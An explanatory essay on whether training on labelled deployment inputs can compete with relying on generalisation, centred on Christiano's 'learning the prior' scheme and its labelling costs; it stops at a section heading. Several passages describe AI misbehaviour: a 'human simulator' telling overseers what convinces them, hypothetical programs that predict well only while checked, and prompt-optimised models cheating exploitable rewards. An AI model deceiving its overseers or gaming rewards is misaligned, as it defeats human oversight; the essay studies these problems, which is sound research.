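# Training on labelled deployment inputs versus relying on broad generalisation: can the safer method compete?

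## Two ways to get good answers on new inputs

Machine learning produces programs from examples. A developer collects inputs paired with the outputs that people want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs come close to those. The program's usefulness then depends on how well it handles new inputs that nobody has paired with an answer. A developer can aim for good behaviour on these inputs in two ways. In deployment-labelled training, the developer collects judgements on the same kind of inputs that the system receives in use, and trains on those. In generalisation-driven training, the developer trains on data that is cheap or already available and relies on the system to behave well on inputs that differ from it.

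Suppose a company has a large archive, D, of forecasting questions from the past ten years and their outcomes, such as whether the incumbent won an election or whether inflation passed 4 per cent by December. The company wants answers to another set of questions, D\*, about the coming ten years. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D\*. Alternatively, the company can hire people to study D, have them forecast a few thousand questions picked at random from D\*, train a network to predict their forecasts, and run that network on the rest of D\*. In the usual approach, the network has to generalise from one decade to the next. In the alternative, people do that part, and the network only has to generalise from some questions about the coming decade to others of the same sort.

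The forecasters' answers are labels. A label is any judgement used as a training signal, such as a correct answer, a rating or a preference between two outputs. Nobody knows yet how the coming decade will turn out, so these labels are opinions, and a network trained on them will also learn the forecasters' mistakes. A big archive may also contain patterns that no person could absorb in a lifetime of reading. AI systems might help the labellers use those patterns. Labels made with this help are called amplified labels. "Learning the prior", a scheme proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tries to put what can be learned from the archive into a form that labellers can use.

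### What can go wrong between D and D\*

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when every item is a random draw from the same source and no draw affects another. A random sample of D\* and the remainder of D\* fit that description closely enough, but D and D\* do not. If labelled and unlabelled questions come from the same source, the company can estimate the network's error rate on the unlabelled ones by keeping some labelled ones out of training and counting the network's errors on them. Questions held back from the archive give no such estimate for the coming decade's questions.

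Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Plaut cites a medical example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on one hospital's X-rays to detect pneumonia. The networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-back X-rays from the original one, so testing only on the held-back X-rays would have overestimated their performance elsewhere.

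Sometimes the training data leave the right answer open, which is a deeper problem than a drop in accuracy. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that is always clear, and then one day finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit everything the robot has seen. More practice on clear counters would not help. The same thing happens in CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers train an agent to collect a coin. During training the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. The agent ended up collecting the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still dodging enemies competently.

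Training arrives at one of the functions that fit the data, and the method's inductive bias, sometimes called the network's prior, determines which one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this bias as a soft preference for the simpler functions among those that fit the data, although the network could represent a huge range of functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper on ideal prediction, reports work by Mingard and colleagues, who set a small network's parameters at random and found that the resulting functions were disproportionately simple. The paper also maintains that every learning method must have some restrictive bias of this kind.

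Every learning method needs an inductive bias, but what counts as simple for a network may not be what a person would find reasonable. Suppose inflation stayed low through the whole archive. "Inflation stays low" and "inflation stays low while central banks keep responding to it" fit D equally well, but they give different predictions in D\* the first time a central bank does nothing. An economist would have a view on which to believe, but which one the network learns depends on its architecture and on details of its training. Inductive bias also matters with i.i.d. data, because it still affects the network's answers to questions it has not seen. In that case, though, testing against the held-back labels would reveal bad answers before anyone relied on them.

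### How developers train language models

Developers of commercial language models combine the two methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Text needs no human labelling at this stage, because the right answer at each point is the next word. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

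Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this later phase of development as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, though artificially generated data has started to reduce the labour needed.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is supposed to track what people prefer. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect human preferences between outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Then they let the language model generate answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The reward model takes a prompt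 x and an output y and returns a number r(x, y). Where a person preferred y to another output y′, the standard training procedure pushes down

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred output scores well above the other. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the motive plainly: the reward model stands in for people because asking people costs money.

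This makes RLHF hard to classify as either method. The preferences are labels, and a developer can collect them on real users' requests. But the reward model then has to generalise to outputs that nobody judged, and those outputs change as training changes the language model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the remedy, which is to have people judge the updated model's outputs (called on-policy data) and refine the reward model on their answers. A developer who keeps doing this on users' requests is doing something close to deployment-labelled training, while one who trains a reward model once on an old set of comparisons and ships the result is mostly relying on generalisation.

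When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the model for passing the check instead of asking a person to judge the answer. Labelling then takes little effort for any input, so the dispute over how much effort it takes is mainly about tasks that need human judgement.

### From labelling everything to labelling a little

The most expensive form of deployment-labelled training is to label every input. In the forecasting example, the hired people would answer all of D\*, leaving nothing for the network to answer. For a system that takes actions, a supervisor would have to approve each action before it happened. Plaut finds constant supervision impractical because the number of supervisors grows with the number of systems and, even with one person per system, people may react too slowly. An AI supervisor would be faster, but it might also misgeneralise.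 Critics who call labelling uncompetitive are probably right if they mean this version.

The company can label a random sample of D\* instead of all of it. Say D\* contains a million questions and a careful forecast takes an hour. Labelling everything would take a million hours. Labelling 5,000 questions would take 5,000 hours, and the company could train on 4,000 of them and hold back 1,000 for testing. If the network departs from the human answer on 5 per cent of those 1,000, its rate over the whole of D\* is very likely within about 1.4 percentage points of that. The margin would be practically the same if D\* held a hundred million questions. Training on a subtle task could need a lot more than 4,000 labels, but that number depends on the difficulty of the task and hardly at all on how many queries come in. The objection that nobody can label billions of queries therefore fails, because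 the amount of labelling need not grow with traffic.

A sample measures a system's average behaviour. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a system that behaves well on its training distribution except that it starts killing people once in every quadrillion decisions, which is too rare for any sample of practical size to include.

A developer can also ask for labels only when the system is uncertain. Hubinger (2020) mentions this in a footnote to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The footnote concerns imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult that same model. The model can replace the human on a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when it is confident and less often when it is not. Hubinger considers this effectively the same as having the human answer every question. Plaut bases a research agenda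 on the idea, with agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations and act cautiously until help arrives.

Labelling the inputs a system flags as uncertain puts labels where the system is likely to learn the most from them, but this has two drawbacks. Flagged inputs are not a random sample, so the system's errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on the inputs it let through. The system also has to recognise when an input is too unfamiliar for it to handle, which is still an unsolved problem. Plaut reports tests by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in CoinRun, where asking for help hands control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Two crude rules did best: asking when the agent's most probable action has a low probability, and asking at random moments during play. Some established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels. Plaut points out that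 asking at random moments works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. A sensible developer would presumably still label a random sample for measurement, even if most labels went to inputs flagged as uncertain.

The discussion so far treats D\* as fixed, but in practice it changes. Plaut notes that a system may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its developer trained it. Under deployment-labelled training, the developer responds by continually labelling a small number of recent inputs and updating the model. The amount of labelling needed then depends on how fast the inputs change. Christiano told Filan that such a system can do bad things for a while when it meets new kinds of input, and that this is tolerable if each decision is low-stakes and the objective is good, because the new data goes back into training.

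Latency is the time, or the number of decisions, between receiving an input and running a model that has trained on its label. If the forecasting network answers 1,000 questions a day, and the forecasters take three days to label new questions and retraining then takes four, the latency is a week, or 7,000 answers. Much of the infrastructure for training on deployment inputs already exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often gather user feedback after release and update their systems through continual fine-tuning, without repeating pretraining. But user feedback is usually a rougher signal than a careful label.

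### What it means to compete

Hubinger compares his 11 proposals on safety and on two kinds of competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The first test allows a method to need more resources than the alternative, since a team that is well ahead can spend some extra. Hubinger considers competitiveness because doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't help anyone. Christiano has a stricter standard and told Filan that he wants his AI to do things as effectively as any other AI.

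Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, calls these burdens alignment taxes, meaning anything extra a developer must spend or give up to get a system that behaves as intended. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The performance tax is lost capability, which Leike proposes to measure by the extra computation needed to make up the loss. If a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100 per cent. The tax can also be negative. In human evaluations on prompts from OpenAI's users, people on average preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model.

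The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback, including the cost of labels. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 cost to develop, most of it independent of the model's size. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into an acceptable product. This was about nine months for GPT-3, then about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data. Those figures come from the period around ChatGPT's first release. Leike did not expect the saving to last, because people would need AI assistance to judge more capable models and the tools for that were unfinished.

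*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar division by considering the race between AI projects. The three sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

| What the developer loses | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Where it arises in deployment-labelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers | Performance tax | Performance | Performance | Labellers who know less than a network fitted to D |
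| Money and effort | Development tax | Cost | Training | Paying for labels and managing the people who give them |
| Time | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training | Latency |

The bottom two rows fit only loosely. Leike means costs that a developer pays before release, whereas a developer who retrains continuously keeps buying labels for as long as the product runs. Latency before release delays the launch, but after release it means worse answers for a while on each new kind of input, or delayed answers if the system waits for someone to help it.

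Whether the safer method can compete therefore depends on two questions. The technical question is whether a network that learns from labels on D\* can answer as well as one fitted directly to D, at a similar cost and without much delay. The other is whether developers would drop the labelled method if it fell somewhat short. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, and that high taxes also deter a firm with no rivals. Kokotajlo's scenarios suggest that the kind of shortfall matters more than its size. If AI improves itself explosively, a project that arrives 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. The same delay matters little if AI spreads through the economy over decades, because cost and quality then determine which project wins.

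## Learning the prior: the procedure and the labels it needs

Christiano proposed learning the prior in 2020. It aims to let labellers answer questions in D\* as though they had studied all of D, even when D is far too big for anyone to read. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, gives a simplified account of the scheme. The scheme specifies what people have to judge clearly enough that we can count the judgements and roughly estimate their cost.

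### Answers that only look right

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition, traces the motive to two of Christiano's earlier essays, "Inaccessible information" and "Better priors as a safety problem". Suppose a network predicts very accurately what Alice will say next, and its developers can check each prediction by waiting for her to speak. To predict this accurately, the network has probably formed some representation of what Alice is thinking. But if the developers ask it whether she is happy, they cannot check the answer. Christiano calls information inaccessible when people cannot check it and a model does not start reporting it as a by-product of learning things they can check.

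The developers could train the network on such questions anyway, by rewarding answers that seem right to them. The network could earn those rewards either by reporting its best estimate of how Alice feels or by working out what the developers would find convincing and saying that. Both policies give correct answers wherever the developers can check, so the training data do not distinguish between them, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

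The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later treatment of the same worry, calls a network that reports what it has worked out a "direct translator" and one that gives the answer a person would give a "human simulator". If a diamond is on its pedestal, both answer yes when asked whether it is still there. If the diamond is missing but the scene looks the same to an observer, the human simulator still answers yes, while the direct translator answers no.

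Christiano expects human simulators because they may be simpler. A network that already predicts people has most of the machinery for predicting what they will believe, whereas turning its internal representation of Alice into accurate English takes more. If the developers' own labels contain mistakes, the human simulator also scores better in training because it reproduces them. But he also noted that working out the truth and then deciding what to say takes more computation than just reporting the truth, so a training process that favoured less computation might favour honesty. He didn't see how to exploit this without giving up capability.

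The argument concerns competition as well as honesty. Christiano compares a developer who can use only checkable answers to a company that bases every decision on experiments that track easily measured quantities. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because it measures neither. Similarly, an AI system with an easily measured goal, such as making money, could use everything it had learned, while a system meant to serve people's real interests could not if nobody could get the relevant knowledge out of it. This is why Christiano considers bad inductive bias a safety problem, even though it affects every developer who uses neural networks.

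"Better priors as a safety problem" adds a more theoretical argument about universal priors, which are starting beliefs broad enough to cover every computable pattern. A prior P is universal if, for any other computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every possible body of data x. With enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same predictions. With limited data, c can be small enough to matter, and P may favour a program that first works out a better prior and then uses it to predict. Such a program might have goals of its own and predict well only while somebody is checking. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice. He preferred to give the original system the better prior from the start, so that a program inside it would gain nothing by finding one. He hoped to get that prior from people.

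### The procedure, with huskies

Barnes explains the procedure with photographs of dogs. The labellers know dogs but not every breed, and they have no guidebook. The photographs in D are labelled with the breed, and those in D\* are not. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some of the huskies in D\* are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well. Under the wolf rule, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under the snow rule, a husky is whatever appears in a photograph with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Even someone who had never heard of huskies would find the wolf rule more sensible. But a network fitted directly to D won't necessarily favour that rule, so it may get the huskies on grass wrong.

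Christiano introduces the full scheme with two simpler cases. If D and D\* are both small, the labellers can do the task without machine learning. They look through D, see what huskies have in common, and label every photograph in D\*. If D\* is large, they label a random sample of it and a network learns to imitate them, as in the forecasting company's alternative method. The network's training data then includes correctly labelled photographs of huskies on grass.

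Both warm-ups need people who can absorb D, or the part of it relevant to each question. Barnes concedes that this would probably work for dogs, and that a developer could also buy the labellers a guide to breeds. The full scheme is for cases where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to pick up from a few examples. In Christiano's version, D might hold billions of examples, but the labeller only has time for a few pages of background reading.

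Those pages are z. For dogs, z is a set of instructions describing each breed. For forecasts, it might contain a few explicit models for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. Labellers take z as given when they answer, so the problem is to find a good one. The scheme looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every input x and recorded answer y in D. Prior(z) is the probability that people would give z before seeing any of D. The other term, f(y | x, z), is the probability that a person would give to the answer y on input x if they assumed z was true. Networks learn to predict both quantities, so the search can consult the networks instead of asking a person each time.

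The formula is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives it by assuming that the items in D are independent once z is fixed. The probability of z after seeing D is then proportional to Prior(z) times the product of f(y | x, z) over all items in D. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which z scores highest. The formula is useful in practice because people never have to think about more than one item of D at a time. They judge how plausible z is and what it implies about a single photograph, and a computer adds up the results.

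An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose D contains 100 huskies, and labellers following either rule give each one a 90 per cent chance of being a husky. The sums are then equal, ignoring the other breeds. If people find the wolf rule a thousand times more plausible than the snow rule, the wolf rule wins by log 1,000, or about 6.9. But labellers might well apply the snow rule with more confidence, because it is easier to see white pixels than to decide whether a dog looks like a wolf. If they gave each husky a 97 per cent chance under the snow rule, that rule's sum would rise by about 7.5, enough for it to win.

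The advantage from the prior stays constant as D grows, while small differences in fit keep adding up. This is how Bayesian updating should work, and the solution is a better z. It could describe huskies as wolf-like and add that the photographers in this collection happened to find them on snow. Labellers using it could be as confident about D as they were under the snow rule, and would still recognise a husky on grass. The scheme depends on the search finding such a z rather than stopping at a cruder one that fits.

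Everything the scheme learns from D has to go into z. Developers use the recorded answers in D to score z, but never to train f. They train f only on the answers people give when they assume z. If they trained f on the recorded answers, f could learn the snow rule without z, and the contents of z would hardly matter.

z can also express uncertainty, for instance by putting the number of people whom each carrier of a disease infects somewhere between 2 and 3. The prior term then measures how far z's spread of beliefs departs from what people believed beforehand. Barnes told AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast, that the search should end in a whole distribution of beliefs and not a single best guess. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds it hard to see how any version that anyone has spelled out would produce more than the single best guess.

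The labellers then use the best z to label part of D\*. Each sees a photograph, say of a husky on grass, along with the instructions for all the breeds, and gives the probability that the dog is a husky. A final network trains on those labels and answers the rest of D\*. Barnes expects its answers to be correct if it can imitate people's judgements and has plenty of samples to learn from. Very rare failures could still be missed, as with any sample.

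### What people have to judge

The search cannot start until people have judged how plausible some candidate versions of z are. A labeller might see the wolf rule and the snow rule, with no photographs, and say how believable each one is. People also have to judge the answers in D. For this, a labeller sees a photograph from D and a candidate z, and says how likely "husky" would be if z were true. A labeller given the snow rule has to call a poodle in a snowdrift a husky, because the task is to judge what the rule implies, even if the rule is implausible.

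The networks that predict both kinds of judgement become less reliable during the search, because they learned from early versions of z and the search keeps moving to versions unlike those. This is the same distribution shift that the scheme is meant to avoid. Because the search looks for high scores, it also tends to find versions of z that the plausibility network overrates. The developer therefore has to collect new judgements on the current z and retrain both networks as the search goes on, which Barnes makes an explicit step of the procedure. Christiano pointed out that f only has to be accurate near the current z, which ought to keep each round of judgements fairly small.

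Once the search ends, people label a sample of D\* using the winning z. They may also have to help with the search. Christiano and Barnes suggest that labellers write candidate versions of z, or small changes to the current one, so that a network can learn to propose similar ones.

Hardly anyone could say whether the log probability of a three-page document is −40 or −60. Barnes calls such direct questions unreasonable and would have labellers compare pairs instead. For example, they might judge which of two sets of instructions is more plausible, or whether a particular dog is more likely to be a husky or a malamute given a set of instructions. A network then learns scores that predict these choices, as the reward model does in RLHF.

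Comparisons are quicker and people can answer them more consistently, but they don't measure how much more plausible one version of z is than another. That matters because the formula adds the plausibility of z to a sum over D. If every labeller preferred the wolf rule, their choices would look the same whether they considered it ten times more plausible or a million times. A developer would also need some questions that measure the size of the gap, such as Christiano's suggestion of asking for the ratio of two probabilities.

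People's sense of plausibility may also be unreliable. Science exists partly because people are bad at guessing which claims are true, and z might contain thousands of claims that affect one another. Barnes has answered that science mostly improves the evidence, which enters the formula through the sum over D. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the many theories that fit their evidence. People also don't have to rate all of z at once if they can say whether a given change makes it more or less plausible. If people with AI help decided that the network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. This seems right, but nobody has shown that judgements about small changes add up to a sensible judgement about a long document.

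*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes the nearest thing to a working example, a small system that learns concepts by writing hypotheses in English. In one task, people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to the same hidden set. A language model proposes up to about a hundred hypotheses, such as "powers of two", and the system weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the examples. Ellis adjusted the prior to make the system's predictions match the average ratings of eight people. With 50 to 100 hypotheses, the predictions very closely matched ratings that were not used in the fitting. An untuned prior taken from a language model did fairly well, and hypotheses written in Python did much worse than hypotheses in English.

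Ellis's system inferred people's priors from how they generalised, without asking anyone how plausible a hypothesis was. This suggests an easier way to get those labels than comparing documents. The system needed no human judgements of fit either, because a program could check whether 64 is a power of two. In another task, which used earlier data from 1,596 people learning logical rules about coloured shapes, Ellis reports that tuning the prior to people also made the system more accurate on average. That supports Christiano's premise that human priors are good. But researchers had designed those rules for people to learn, and each hypothesis was a short phrase, which is much easier to judge than a z that summarises ten years of economic data would be.

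Another way to reduce the work of labelling plausibility is to have a language model do it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies automatic searches for better prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. It steers the search towards instructions that read naturally by using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Penalising high-perplexity prompts gives tighter theoretical limits on error when examples are scarce, and the paper also reports better performance on new examples. Perplexity would filter out gibberish with very little effort. It is a weaker guide to whether a claim is true, since a false claim such as "huskies are the dogs in the snowy photographs" can read naturally.

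### A ledger with invented numbers

Nobody has published a count of the labels a full run of the scheme would take, so the figures below are invented. They are 5,000 comparisons between versions of z over the whole search, five rounds of 10,000 judgements about answers in D, and 20,000 labels on D\*. Each judgement is assumed to take ten minutes.

| Judgement | Number | Hours | When the developer pays again |
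|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two versions of z is more plausible | 5,000 | 833 | When z needs revising |
| How likely an answer in D is, given z | 50,000 | 8,333 | When z needs revising |
| The answer to a question in D\*, given z | 20,000 | 3,333 | When D\* shifts |
| Total | 75,000 | 12,500 | |

That is about seven years of full-time work for one person. A competing developer who fits a network directly to D needs no new labels. Having people label D\* from their own knowledge, without any z, would take 3,333 hours. Finding z therefore accounts for the other 9,167 hours, nearly three-quarters of the total, and its only benefit is better-informed labellers. Ten minutes is generous for a photograph but very little for a forecast that depends on pages of background. These figures don't include what an hour of this work costs.

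The number of human labels does not have to grow with the size of D. If D held a billion items and the search tried a thousand versions of z on all of them, the sum would need a trillion values of f. The network supplies those values, and people only have to label enough examples for it to learn how they judge. AXRP's interview with Barnes makes the same point about debate, a related scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Once a reward model has learned from human judges, it can judge the debates in their place.

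A developer can also spread the 9,167 hours over many uses. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of two AI systems debating how to solve a physics problem. One has found that reasoning about energy usually works, the other claims the same for reasoning about forces, and neither has any argument beyond its method's track record. They would have to go back through the training data to settle each such dispute. Learning the prior goes through the data once and produces an object that people can consult from then on. If the company in the ledger used one z for ten batches of D\*, each needing its own 20,000 labels, it would spend 4,250 hours per batch.

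How often the company pays for each item depends on what changes. If people start sending in photographs taken at night, D\* has shifted but huskies still look like wolves. The labellers can keep the same z and label a new sample, perhaps a much smaller one if the final network needs only a little correction. If a new breed appears, z doesn't cover it, and the developer needs labelled examples of the breed and more search. z would go out of date more easily in forecasting than in classifying dogs. A z that describes how central banks respond to inflation could work on new questions for years, then become false within a week when a government changes the rules. So even the shareable part of the cost recurs from time to time, and it might recur often in a fast-moving field.

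The most obvious way to save labelling time is to avoid collecting the 50,000 judgements about answers in D. Current language models follow written instructions well, so a developer could give one of them z and a photograph, and use its answer in place of f. That would save 8,333 hours. But the developer would have to trust the model to read z as a labeller would, even when z is strange, which relies to a small extent on the generalisation that the scheme tries to avoid. The developer could use a few thousand human judgements to measure how much the model and the labellers disagree. On the invented figures, 5,000 judgements would take 833 hours, leaving a saving of 7,500 hours.

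### How hard the search is

Collecting labels is only part of the work of training. Christiano said the scheme could compete only if finding z were nearly as easy as fitting f directly to D, and he thought finding z looked harder. A good z may be more difficult to find than a good network. A network that must answer correctly under any z has more to learn than one that just answers, and training it while z keeps changing may cause further problems. *Notes on Learning the Prior* still quotes him as "relatively optimistic", on the grounds that researchers tend to solve concrete machine-learning problems unless they are impossible.

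Finding z is difficult partly because z is text. When developers train a network, they can use calculus to work out how to adjust each numerical setting to reduce the error. They can't do this with text, so they have to search over documents by trying changes and checking the results. Christiano hoped to avoid this problem by training a network to imitate how people explore ideas, then using calculus to search over that network's internal numbers.

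Barnes describes another option, in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that one unit detects dog ears and that the final unit detects huskies. The developer can start from a network already fitted to D, which gives the search a much better starting point. Labellers would instead judge plausibility by checking whether the notes make sense given how the parts connect. If a unit marked "snow" could activate the husky unit with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would rate z as less plausible. Christiano later came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network in some way like this. Judging an annotated network would surely take longer than ten minutes. Nobody knows whether people could understand one well enough to judge it at all, or whether their answers could then match the network's.

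Searching over text has become much more practical since Christiano wrote. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another to raise its reward. What GEPA learns is stored as readable text, as it would be in z. They compared GEPA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the network's weights, on three tasks with exploitable scoring rules. On two of the tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA examples of the reinforcement-trained model's behaviour closed part of the gap.

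The shortfall suggests that performance may suffer, although higher reward on these tasks partly reflected more cheating. Biddulph and colleagues also found that the instructions usually described the cheating openly. When they had a language model delete those parts, cheating became less common and true performance generally improved. They add that each run produces just one prompt, which a person could read carefully. If a single reading at the end could replace most of the 5,000 plausibility comparisons, the procedure would need slightly fewer labels. But a search with no plausibility term may never find the sensible version of z, and a reader can only delete the faulty parts of the version it did find.

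The results of text search also depend heavily on the method and the starting point. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. A different method, which tests several explanations for the errors and sometimes restarts at random, reached 87.57 per cent from the same prompt. So a poor result from one text search is weak evidence about how well the best z could perform.

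None of these experiments tests the whole scheme, in which people judge and apply z under a known shift between D and D\*. Barnes described imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". She told AXRP that no version she and her colleagues had in mind seemed like it would work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. Five years later, a commenter on the post by Biddulph and colleagues noted that it resembled imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on it.

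## Whether assisted human labels can match a network trained directly on the data

Even if the company finds a good z and pays for every judgement in the ledger, its answers may still be poor. A network that imitates the company's forecasters may average out their individual mistakes, but otherwise it will be about as accurate as they are. If the forecasters get 70 per cent of the coming decade's questions right, and a rival's network trained directly on the archive gets 80 per cent right, the company will have paid more for less accurate answers.

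The two methods should be compared on D\*, where the shift can reduce the network's accuracy. If the change of decade cuts that accuracy to 60 per cent, the forecasters win even without z. But often most of D\* looks much like D, and there the network keeps nearly all of its advantage. So Christiano wanted the labelled method to do at least as well as direct fitting even when D and D\* come from the same source. He conceded that people working from a few pages of background wouldn't match someone who had spent years practising on D, let alone a network. Labellers have an easier job if they only check answers, but they still need enough knowledge to do that.

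### How much z has to hold

A reader called jon_crescent questioned Christiano about this in the comments under *Learning the prior* (2020), the post that proposed the scheme. jon_crescent said that people who have never seen D have to outperform a network that has learned from all of it, and that z is supposed to make this possible. This seems to assume that D compresses into a small core. Records of the planets' movements do, because someone who knows the laws of physics and the planets' current positions can predict next year's positions without the old records. It is less obvious that ten years of economic data would compress so well.

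Christiano thought the assumption was right, because the rival's network doesn't keep a copy of D either. Training compresses D into the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and z only has to compete with those. He therefore expected z to be roughly the size of the weights. The argument shows that a good enough compression exists, since the network is one, but not that people could read it. Christiano's main reservation was that a competitive z would have to look a lot like a network's weights, so the scheme might only restate the original problem.

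A network's size gives a rough estimate of how long z would be. A network with 8 billion weights, which is small for a language model, takes up 16 billion bytes at two bytes per weight. English text takes about six bytes per word, so a document of that size would have about 2.7 billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about a century to read it once. The estimate is crude, because developers can often store weights in fewer bytes and prose stores facts inefficiently. But z would fit on a few pages only if the estimate were about a million times too high.

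z can leave out whatever the labellers already know, though. The network had to learn from data what a dog is and that elections have winners, and no labeller needs a document to explain either. A company with a narrow D, such as sales records for one product, might need only a short z. If D is the text that a language model pretrains on, z has to cover everything useful in that text that the labellers don't know, in every field at once.

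### Whether helpers bring the problem back

Labellers could use a z that is too long to read if AI systems found the relevant passages for them. For example, two systems could debate a forecast, each citing the parts of z that support its side. jon_crescent objected that these helpers are neural networks too. If the company trains them to help with old questions from D and then uses them on new questions from D\*, it is again relying on untested generalisation across the same distribution shift.

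Christiano answered that the company should either train separate helpers for D and D\* or train one helper on both, and never train a helper only on D and then run it on D\*. This is possible because the helpers learn from people's judgements about what z implies, and people can make those judgements before anyone knows the outcome. jon_crescent accepted this. The approach requires more supervision, because people have to oversee the helpers' training on D\* as well as label a sample of it, and repeat some of that work whenever D\* changes.

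jon_crescent suggested that the company could skip z if it has to train helpers on D\* anyway. Christiano replied that helpers without D might beat unaided people but would still do worse than a network that had learned from D. jon_crescent then proposed letting the helpers consult D directly, in which case z would be worth having mainly if it were much smaller than D and the company could reuse it. Christiano pointed out that the helpers would still have to work out what to do with D at least as well as ordinary training does. jon_crescent found this compelling but not decisive, and the exchange ended there.

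### Text, a model that writes text, or an annotated network

Christiano and Barnes considered several forms that z could take. Plain text is easy to read when it is short, but it is hard to search. Barnes described a bigger problem in *Imitative Generalisation*: some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. She imagined a blind person labelling photographs of dogs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are, pixel by pixel, before they could mention ears or tails. Sighted labellers don't need those steps because they can see the edges. But nobody has a natural sense for how proteins fold, so instructions for that task might be just as laborious for everyone.

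For a longer z, Christiano originally proposed having another model produce the text on request. Given a number i, the model would output the ith word of z, so z could run to trillions of words without anyone writing it out. He doubted that one long text would work even then. He preferred a tree, in which each complicated idea breaks down into slightly simpler ones until the pieces are short enough to read.

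The developer could then use gradients to search over a short list of numbers that controls what the model writes. But the developer would first have to train the model to write sensible candidates for z, which Christiano described as an open research problem in itself. Labellers would read only a few passages for each question, but they would depend on their helpers to pick the right ones.

In this form, some passages of z might also have no effect on the answers in D but strongly affect the answers in D\*, and the search would never have tested them. Christiano replied that the model judging z's plausibility would have a reason to look up any such passage to show that z was needlessly complicated, so every passage should come under scrutiny during training. This works only if the judging model is good at finding such passages in an enormously long text. About a year after the original post,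 Christiano said he had generally moved away from this approach and was working instead on the case where people have plenty of time to study a z as large as the weights. He expected a solution there to extend easily to people with less time.

A network annotated with notes on what its parts do is the easiest form to search, and it also solves the blind labeller's problem. The labeller can run the network on a photograph, learn from the notes that the active units are for pointed ears and a fluffy coat, and conclude that the dog may be a husky. The notes can be much shorter than a full set of instructions because they don't have to explain how the network finds edges.

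The notes are hard to check, and this form is also less safe. When a labeller relies on an ear detector without understanding it, the label depends on how well that detector generalises. If every photograph in D was taken in daylight, the detector might miss ears at night, and the labeller would have no way to tell.

### Judging a document that nobody can read

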